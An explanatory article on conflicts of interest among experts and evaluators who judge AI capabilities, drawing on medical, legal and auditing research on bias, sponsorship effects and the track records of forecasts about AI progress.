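# Conflicts of interest in expert judgement about AI capabilities, and independent third-party evaluation

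## Who judges what AI can do, and what is a conflict of interest?

People who judge what AI systems can do often stand to gain or lose from the answer. Company researchers often hold shares in the firms whose models they describe, professors may need those firms' permission to study the models, and testing organisations may take the firms' money. These people have a conflict of interest, which means that a secondary interest, such as money or reputation, risks distorting a judgement that should serve another purpose. Most of the careful thinking about this problem comes from medicine and law, where people have debated it for decades. The main remedy proposed for AI is third-party evaluation, meaning testing or review by a body that is neither the developer (the company or group that builds a model) nor a customer with an interest in the system.

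### What a capability claim depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In 2026, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5, a model from the US developer Anthropic, scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. That score ranked second. Vals AI also published a score of 55.56% for the same model on the same questions, which ranked 94th.

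*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* attributes the gap to Anthropic's filters, which screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and kept flagged prompts from reaching Fable 5. Testers could use a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback to answer those questions, or count them as failed. The 93% therefore credits Fable 5 with some of Opus 4.8's answers, while the 56% marks it wrong on questions it never received. Neither figure is a mistake, because they roughly reflect what customers get with the fallback on and off, respectively. The choice made little difference on Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work (75.14% against 74.92%).

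Capability means what an AI system can do under stated conditions, including the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow it. Tools alone can change a score by several points. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. According to an online summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on it by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, with a limit of three million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Another Claude model graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked them up.

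Budgets vary just as much. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that the model, which was released in November 2026, got the highest score on an index of nine benchmarks, 65 points. Each task took an average of 44 minutes and cost an average of $26.54, while the median time for comparable models was about 13 minutes. Someone who plans to spend 50 cents a task has no reason to expect the same results.

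A model's score depends on how many attempts testers allow and how many must succeed. Suppose a model solves each task half the time, and its attempts are independent. With five attempts per task, it scores about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵) if testers require at least one success, but about 3% (0.5⁵) if they require all five attempts to succeed.

How benchmarks are graded can also change how models rank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still scored higher than Fable 5.2 on two benchmarks where a judge assesses a finished piece of work, although Fable 5.2 did better on many others. The benchmarks also test different tasks, so grading may not fully explain the results.

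Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, underlies all these choices. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the methods the institute uses: rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools or queries it repeatedly. Too little of this work makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by tuning it on the same tasks they then score it on, so the institute keeps the two sets apart. In a piece from before February 2025, it admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a motivated user could get out of a model. Comparisons with people involve similar choices, such as whether the human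 volunteers have internet access, how long they get, and whether they are paid to try hard.

An outsider can rarely check any of this alone. Independent organisations could not test Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its strongest safeguards, because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Even professionals had trouble testing Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch to the weaker model appeared only in a separate log. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days. The conditions for testing can also change. Anthropic changed how one set of safeguards behaved and then revised its system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

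Other claims rest on knowledge that only the developer has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with helping the company's engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". That may well be right, but only those engineers know what was infeasible before. A legislator or hospital manager who has to act on such claims must rely on someone else's judgement.

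### Whose word, and what they stand to gain

Writers on medical ethics usually divide interests into two groups, as in *Understanding “interests”*. Financial interests include fees, paid board seats and shares, while non-financial interests include friendships, political beliefs and the wish for status. The same division works for people who judge what AI can do. The table lists stakes that commonly go with each role, though a given individual may have none of them.

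| Kind of expert | What they are well placed to know | Stakes they may have |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Unreleased models, internal test results, failed runs | Salary, equity, pride in the product, loyalty to colleagues |
| Academics | Methods, and one subject in depth | Research funding or free computing from developers, access to models, recognition, commitment to a theory |
| Forecasters | Trends, and the record of past predictions | A reputation tied to a published forecast, consulting income |
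| Public critics | Overlooked failures and exaggerated claims | Book sales and speaking fees, an audience that expects criticism, ideology |
| Members of affected professions | What the job involves beyond the testable parts | Future income, the standing of the profession |
| Evaluators | Results under controlled conditions | Fees, continued access to models, friends and former colleagues at the developers |

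People who know a lot about an AI system often have a stake in how it is judged. An engineer who has watched a model fail for six months usually knows more about it than an outside professor, and probably owns shares in the company. Excluding everyone with an interest would therefore exclude much of the expertise, so a workable definition of a conflict of interest has to allow that someone can have one and still be worth hearing.

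### The definition and its three parts

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest is "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A 2009 committee of the US Institute of Medicine gave this definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, drawing on a 1993 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

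The primary interest is whatever the judgement is supposed to serve, such as the patient's welfare when a doctor chooses a treatment, or an accurate estimate for the people who will rely on it when someone advises on AI.

The secondary interest is anything else the expert might want from the answer, including money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The committee considers most of these interests legitimate, even desirable, as long as they don't outweigh the primary interest. It concentrates on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, though not necessarily more corrupting. It adds that small gifts may sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence.

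The third part, the risk of undue influence, is the one people most often misread. It describes the situation a person is in, whatever that person then does. Suppose a parliamentary committee appoints an engineer who holds shares in the developer she works for to advise on whether the company's newest model can finish a week-long programming project unaided. She replies that it manages about half of such projects, and a year later outside testers find the same. She still had a conflict of interest when she answered, because her answer could have affected the value of her shares and the legislators had no means of checking it that day.

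A conflict is therefore different from bias, error and fraud, although it can lead to any of them. Bias is a lean in one direction across many judgements, and a forecaster with nothing at stake can be biased because they trust trend lines too much. A professor who tests a model with a clumsy prompt and concludes that it can't do algebra has made an error, and may have no stake in the result. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, as when a tester deletes the failed runs before calculating the score. Someone who says the engineer has a conflict is not accusing her of any of these.

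Experts tend to resent being told that they have a conflict of interest, and the Institute of Medicine's committee considered two of their replies. One is that they would never let money sway them. The committee answers that outsiders usually can't establish motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The other is that they should be judged on their results, not their finances. The committee answers that many of the people affected can't assess the results, that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls on which honest experts could disagree.

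That second reply is stronger for AI than for medicine. Anyone with an account and some money can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, which is much easier than repeating a drug trial. But this works only when the model has been released and the test conditions are fully described, and the claims that matter most for policy are often about models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

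Some hard choices can be mistaken for conflicts of interest. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus. She has a duty to the public to report her findings in full, but also a duty to the public to keep the details secret. Both duties are primary, so the committee would call this a conflict of obligation rather than a conflict of interest.

Lawyers use an older definition based on duty. The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, traces it to the law on fiduciaries, people whom others trust with their property or affairs. Under this definition, someone has a conflict of interest when they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also have incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach that obligation. Rodwin thinks the Institute of Medicine's wording strays from legal usage and invites confusion.

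When applied to AI, the legal definition shows that the same person can have a conflict of interest in one setting and not in another, which the other definition can obscure. When the engineer praises the model to a customer, everybody knows she is selling it, and her duty is to her employer. When she advises the parliamentary committee, she has a duty to judge on its behalf, and her shares conflict with that duty. Much public talk about AI falls between these cases, since a company scientist on a podcast is introduced as an expert but has no legal duty to the listeners. The Institute of Medicine's broader wording suits such cases better, because listeners rely on the scientist even without a legal duty.

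### Do beliefs and ambitions count?

The longest-running dispute over the definition of a conflict of interest is about whether non-financial interests count. This matters a great deal for AI because many prominent people have tied their reputations to a view of how fast the technology will advance.

Bero and Grundy (2016) argue for a narrow definition of conflict of interest in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*. They open with a Scottish judge who rejected a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco in 2005 and thought the company's well-paid experts less biased than unpaid ones who had spent their careers on the subject. To avoid conclusions like that, they propose three rules of thumb. A conflict of interest is something a person could in theory get rid of, as one can sell shares but can't discard one's training. It biases judgement in a predictable direction.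 Its effects can also spread far beyond one individual, as when an industry's sponsorship biases a whole literature. They argue that beliefs and the desire for fame fail these tests, because a scientist can seek fame on either side of a question. Personal relationships can pass the first two, so Bero and Grundy do accept some non-financial conflicts.

They also worry about who gets excluded, and cite an analysis of experts whom the US drug regulator's advisory panels had excluded over "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and no expert had been excluded for supporting a product.

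Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, reply that there is no meaningful conceptual difference between financial and non-financial conflicts of interest, even if the two need different handling. Their starkest example is the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated to satisfy scientific curiosity. They add that money and status often come together, since a promotion brings both, and that a panel can ask members to declare their beliefs without excluding anyone.

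Most medical writers on the subject agree with them. Bauer, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, examined 206 publications and found that 198 treated competing non-financial interests as conflicts, while seven argued against doing so. But about 45% of the publications were editorials, letters and other commentary, and only six discussed actual instances in research or publication. The count is therefore a measure of opinion among people who write about the subject, and is weak evidence of how much harm such interests do.

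Wiersma and colleagues seem to be right about the concept. A secondary interest need not be financial, and a forecaster who has publicly named a year for human-level AI clearly has something to lose if the evidence shifts. Bero and Grundy's rules are still useful for deciding what to do about an interest once someone has identified it. Access to unreleased models, for example, isn't money, but an evaluator could give it up, it pushes the evaluator towards keeping the developer happy, and it can affect every organisation that depends on the same few companies. It passes all three rules, so even on the narrow reading it should count as a conflict. A general conviction that AI is overhyped, or that it will soon transform everything, doesn't clearly pass any of them. An evaluator can't sell off a conviction, so the sensible response is to declare it and ensure that people with the opposite conviction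 also take part.

### First, second and third parties

Conformity assessment shows whether a product, system or process meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that defines its terms, distinguishes three kinds of assessor. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the thing being tested, or that is itself being tested. The second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. The third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Anthropic is a first party when it tests Claude, a bank is a second party when it tries Claude before signing a contract, and Vals AI is a third party when it runs its benchmarks on Claude.

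Labels such as "first-party" describe who conducts a test, and a single result can combine work by outsiders and the developer. Outside researchers wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but a developer that runs them on its own model and chooses the tools and the grader is still conducting a first-party test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) list conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when AI companies assess their own models, and note that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes unclear.

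Impartiality is a separate matter from being a first or third party. It means judging by the evidence alone, without favouring any party's interest in the result, which the standard describes as objectivity about the outcome. A first party can be impartial, as the engineer with the correct estimate may have been. A third party can also be biased. The standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so a laboratory that earns most of its income from one developer could still qualify as a third party while its staff hope for a particular answer. A stricter form of independence requires freedom from ties and dependence that would let an interested party influence the judgement, and it has to be tested separately.

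## How does a stake distort the judgement of an honest expert?

An expert with a stake in an answer can try hard to be fair and still lean towards the answer that suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the experiments and distinguished two kinds of motive. People who only want to be right tend to think longer and use whichever method they consider best, while people who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it.

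Even so, people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argues that they try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and drop the conclusion they wanted if they can't. They don't notice that what they wanted to believe determined which facts came to mind, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity".

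In one of Kunda's own experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Prior beliefs about caffeine probably don't explain this, because men presumably held the same beliefs and showed no such difference. The women also showed it only when the article described a serious risk. In a later experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study on caffeine rated its methods less sound than other readers did, though they could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones.

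Suppose a model finishes 10 of 20 week-long programming projects unaided. An engineer with shares in its developer may study the ten failures and find that some of the instructions were ambiguous. A contract programmer who competes for such work may study the ten successes and find that some projects resembled code already on the internet. Both may be right, but each has checked only half of the results for faults, so the engineer's estimate ends up above 50% and the programmer's below it.

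### One case file, two readings

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, tested whether people can read evidence impartially once they have a side. They staged a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two participants, one on each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and each predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The judge had awarded $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

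Participants gained by predicting accurately. In one version, anyone who came within $5,000 of the award earned an extra dollar (Autor, 2006, lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs still predicted almost twice as much as defendants on average. In that paper's own experiment, with 98 business students, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783 under the ordinary rules, and 35% of pairs failed to settle.

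Pairs who disagreed more about the award were also less likely to settle, but a third factor, such as stubbornness, could have caused both. The researchers therefore varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and made their predictions. The pairs who learned their side late settled more often, although they had the same facts and the same money at stake. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. On that account, having a side affects how people read the file, and it has less effect on an estimate they have already formed.

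This part of the evidence is weaker than it first looked. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success, partly because one-sided weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the difference they found. The gap between the two sides' predictions is better established than the benefit of learning one's side late.

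Warning people about the bias didn't help. Participants who knew about it expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune. Making participants write down the weaknesses of their own case cut the average gap to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave participants a stronger reason to report their true opinions in private by paying them for accuracy. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a confidential valuation, and earned $3 if it fell within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had set. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their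 role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

Some of these advisers received a fixed fee, so they gained nothing from a high or low price, but they still leaned towards their client. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, though with only 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the result holds more widely, an employee who sells their shares in a developer may keep much of their bias because they still work for that developer.

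The engineer and the contract programmer would have similar trouble interpreting the same log of the model's 20 runs. In one run, the model stops to ask what the customer meant. The engineer can treat the question as good practice and count the project as finished unaided, while the programmer can count the answer the model received as help. Each might sincerely expect an outside tester to agree with them.

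### How auditors come to agree with their clients

The experiments lasted about an hour, whereas an expert may work with the same client for years. US law requires publicly traded companies to hire outside auditors, who check the accounts on behalf of investors but are paid by the company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that auditors in this position usually give way to the client gradually and without noticing, a process they call moral seduction.

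The paper offers a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen might have come to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules permit. The next year, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would mean explaining the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did. The paper doesn't document this sequence year by year.

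Several features of the job push auditors towards leniency. A company's managers choose the auditor and can replace it, and auditors often go on to work for their clients. By 1999 the big accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing, often for the companies they audited. An auditor who objects disappoints people they see every day and may lose the account at once, while a lawsuit over a lenient audit is uncertain and years away.

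The evidence for each of these pressures is mixed. Moore and colleagues cite several studies in which audit decisions got worse as the auditor's relationship with the client lengthened, but they accept that the studies of consulting fees disagree. They also explain why direct proof, such as an incriminating email, is unlikely. Proving that fees corrupted a particular audit is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, and an auditor whose bias is unconscious has no corrupt intention to write down.

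An organisation that tests a developer's models every year could drift in the same way. Suppose it again sees 10 successes in 20 runs. In the first year it agrees to leave out two failed runs because a server crashed, which is reasonable, and reports 10 out of 18, or 56%. The next year it also leaves out three runs that reached the time limit, so a model no better than the last one scores 10 out of 15, or 67%. The drift could also go downwards. If a high score would require the developer to add expensive safeguards, the testers might first discount a success in which the model found a hint in the files, and later discount every success that took more than one attempt.

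### Who ends up giving the opinion

A group of experts can lean one way even if no member's stake has distorted their judgement. Suppose that programmers split evenly on whether models will soon handle week-long projects, and that the believers are three times as likely to join an AI developer. Three quarters of the recruits will then be believers. Each may have reached that view honestly, before having any stake, but a survey of the developer's staff will still find a much larger share of believers than there is in the profession. The same sorting can also lower estimates. Programmers who doubt the models may be more likely to stay in work that competes with the models, and an editor who wants a critical article will probably ask someone already known for criticism.

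The closest evidence again comes from auditing. Moore and colleagues note that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Lenient firms should therefore keep more of their clients. But their evidence that hiring and firing lowers audit quality is only indirect, and a client choosing a firm is not quite the same as a person choosing a career.

Selection and motivated reasoning need different remedies. The remedy for selection is to ask people who were selected in a different way. Selling shares doesn't change a view that someone held before buying them, and asking a hundred employees instead of one doesn't help if they were all selected in the same way.

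### What sponsorship does to medical research

Institutions can add further bias through their choices about what to study and what to publish. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It reports the differences as risk ratios, which show how many times as often something happened in the company-sponsored studies as in the others.

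| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
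| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

Sponsored studies were no worse than other studies at assigning patients randomly, concealing the assignment or following patients up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). Cochrane concludes that standard checks on a study's methods can't explain the bias.

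A sponsor can influence a trial's result before the first patient enrols by choosing the question and the comparator, which is the treatment the new drug is tested against. A company that tests its painkiller against a low dose of an older one can randomise and blind the trial perfectly and still make its product look better than it is. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways the reviewers think bias could enter, including the analysis of the data, selective reporting of favourable results, and "spin" in the conclusions.

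The pattern could also arise without bias if companies mainly sponsored trials of drugs that really are better. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) avoided this problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs under different sponsors. ScienceBlog reported that Effexor, Wyeth's antidepressant, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three others. Three trials are very few, but across the whole set of trials, a drug looked substantially more effective when its maker was the sponsor.

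The trials compared the same drugs, so the choice of comparator can't explain the gap. Differences in dose, length, size and patients didn't explain it either. Publication bias, the tendency of unfavourable trials to stay unpublished, was an important factor. Oostrom adds that registering trials before they start may overcome this bias, since a registered trial is harder to hide.

AI developers have at least as much control over the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that the leading companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and which results are published. Its writers work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest of their own. A developer could run its model on five sets of programming projects and publish only the two best results,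 both accurate. An association of software contractors could run the same model under strict conditions on twenty old, badly documented systems and publish an equally accurate list of failures.

### Do expertise and professional norms protect against bias?

Professionals often reply that training, ethical codes and fear for their reputation protect their judgement. Gary Shamis, who then chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, told the US securities regulator in 2000 that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". Most participants in the lawsuit experiments were students, so this claim is worth testing on people with professional experience.

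In a 2010 paper, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because the consent form had "bias" in its title and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just shut down in disgrace. The difference between the two groups' own valuations of the disputed items was not statistically significant.

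Forensic experts show a similar bias. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law-journal article on decisions to settle lawsuits, reports that psychologists who believe the prosecution hired them assign higher risk scores to criminal defendants than those who believe the defence did. Both groups are given the same facts, so the belief must change how they interpret the case.

Experience doesn't seem to make lawyers less optimistic about their own cases. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers with real cases heading for trial, who often predicted better outcomes than they got. SALT (2010), an organisation of law teachers, noted that recent graduates and veterans were equally likely to overestimate their chances. General overconfidence could explain these predictions even if the lawyers' stake had no effect,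 so the survey is better evidence that experience fails to correct a bias than that a stake creates one.

None of these professionals was judging AI, so these studies don't show whether AI experts lean the same way. But expertise does not seem to make people immune to a stake. There is more support for the weaker claim that professional standards limit the damage. Even the auditors who imagined working for the company rejected its accounts 71% of the time, although the researchers had chosen aggressive accounting. Sponsored drug trials did well on blinding, where the standard is specific and outsiders can check it.

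Norms probably protect judgement least where an expert has to use discretion, and testing an AI model involves a lot of it. A tester who would never alter a score may sincerely decide that the model should have had a longer time limit.

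## Do experts with a stake over- or underestimate AI?

A stake in AI can bias an expert's estimate upward or downward, so knowing that an expert has one isn't enough to predict the direction. The evidence comes from surveys comparing groups of experts, predictions later checked against results, and one randomised trial.

### Who gains from a high estimate, and who from a low one

A developer that needs investors has a reason to overstate what its models will do. High estimates also help it recruit researchers and get its leaders meetings with ministers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's comment that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing".

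People who warn about AI can also gain from high estimates. A charity that studies catastrophic risks, for example, will probably raise money more easily if the technology looks powerful. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of a large survey of AI researchers object to its organisers' links with effective altruism, a movement that funds a lot of research on AI risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

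The reasons to understate AI's capabilities get less attention. A developer that reports its model is good at hacking invites regulation, and may have to pay for safeguards or face lawsuits over damage. Professionals may play down AI because clients who think it is capable will pay them less. A critic who has said for ten years that the technology doesn't work has a reputation to defend.

These incentives can be weaker than they look. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people who predicted the year's developments. Many of those who explained their answers expected developers to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, a benchmark based on professional hacking competitions, to avoid scrutiny. The median forecast for the best score was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%.

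One person can have incentives both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. A chief executive may tell investors that a model will soon do the work of whole departments, and then tell legislators that it is too limited to need a licence. In a smaller case, the forecaster Robert de Neufville mentions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasting systems. Good results for those systems help the company, but they also lower the value of human forecasters like him.

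### What surveys of experts show

AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts a collection of published predictions by who made them. As of 2015, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do) expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The difference was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

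People who have built a career on AGI gain if others think it is close, but they may have chosen the career because they already thought so. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* puts the typical gap between their predictions and other people's at about two decades, and treats that as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection. It adds that AGI researchers might know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers selection, excessive optimism about one's own projects and real expertise as possible causes, but all three would produce similar graphs of the predictions, so the data can't show which is responsible.

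Comparing surveys is risky because small changes in a question can matter more than who answers it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The date was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation (*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*), even though Grace had meant "task" to be broad enough to include occupations. This 69-year difference is more than three times the typical gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of their colleagues.

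The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts, avoids this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. According to *Introducing LEAP*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. If working in the industry strongly affected people's estimates, the industry group should stand out, and it doesn't. But only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so those employees' estimates could be strongly biased without moving the group's median far.

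*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts by 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and the public. The differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. Every group's median forecast for annual US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%.

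The groups differed more when asked to suppose that AI would surpass people at most work by 2030. Under that assumption, the company employees and policy researchers together expected annual growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5%. The gap could reflect a stake in AI, but it could just as well reflect what economists know about how slowly new technologies spread. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited (3%) completed it, so we don't know how the rest would have answered. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the study, which may therefore have a conflict of interest too.

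### Forecasts checked against results

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes on 38 questions. Some of these questions were about three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

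| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts on the topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the Olympiad result | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
| Average chance given to the Olympiad result and the three benchmark results | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

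Both groups underestimated AI on these four questions, and the superforecasters, who had no obvious stake in the technology, did worse than the experts. On the climate questions, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. The same enthusiasm for a technology, whatever its source, could explain both results. The experts' better forecasts on AI therefore don't show that their interests do no harm, since an expert can lean towards their own field and still be closer to the truth than an outsider.

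Error also varies with the kind of question. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's article mostly expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030. They were almost exactly right about a very hard mathematics benchmark (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and slightly too high on a programming one (88%, against 80.9%). But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach by the end of 2025, predicting $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion.

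AI researchers haven't been especially good at predicting specific milestones. Rethink Priorities checked forecasts from a 2016 survey of researchers and calculated a Brier score of 0.21, where zero is perfect and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Deciding whether some milestones had been met took judgement, such as whether an AI system had mastered the game StarCraft.

Some more recent forecasts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round of LEAP that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Participants predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best model would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member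 of the public 3. On 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

The next round, in May and June, covered disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. Researchers whose funding depends on AI risk have the most to gain from giving high probabilities on questions like this, and it may be decades before anyone can check their forecasts.

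### Company leaders and sceptics on the record

Public statements by company leaders have been much bolder than the panel's forecasts. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". That prediction could still come true, since it runs to the end of 2027. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that to happen in 2050 if it happened at all.

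The first three rows of the table below are all the forecasts by company leaders that AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks public predictions, had settled by 4 September 2026 (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). It had settled no predictions that AI would fail at something, so the last three rows are published low estimates by named people or groups, chosen because later evidence bears on them or because the forecaster is prominent in the debate.

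| Forecaster | Prediction | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI increasingly likely to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | It happened in July 2025 |
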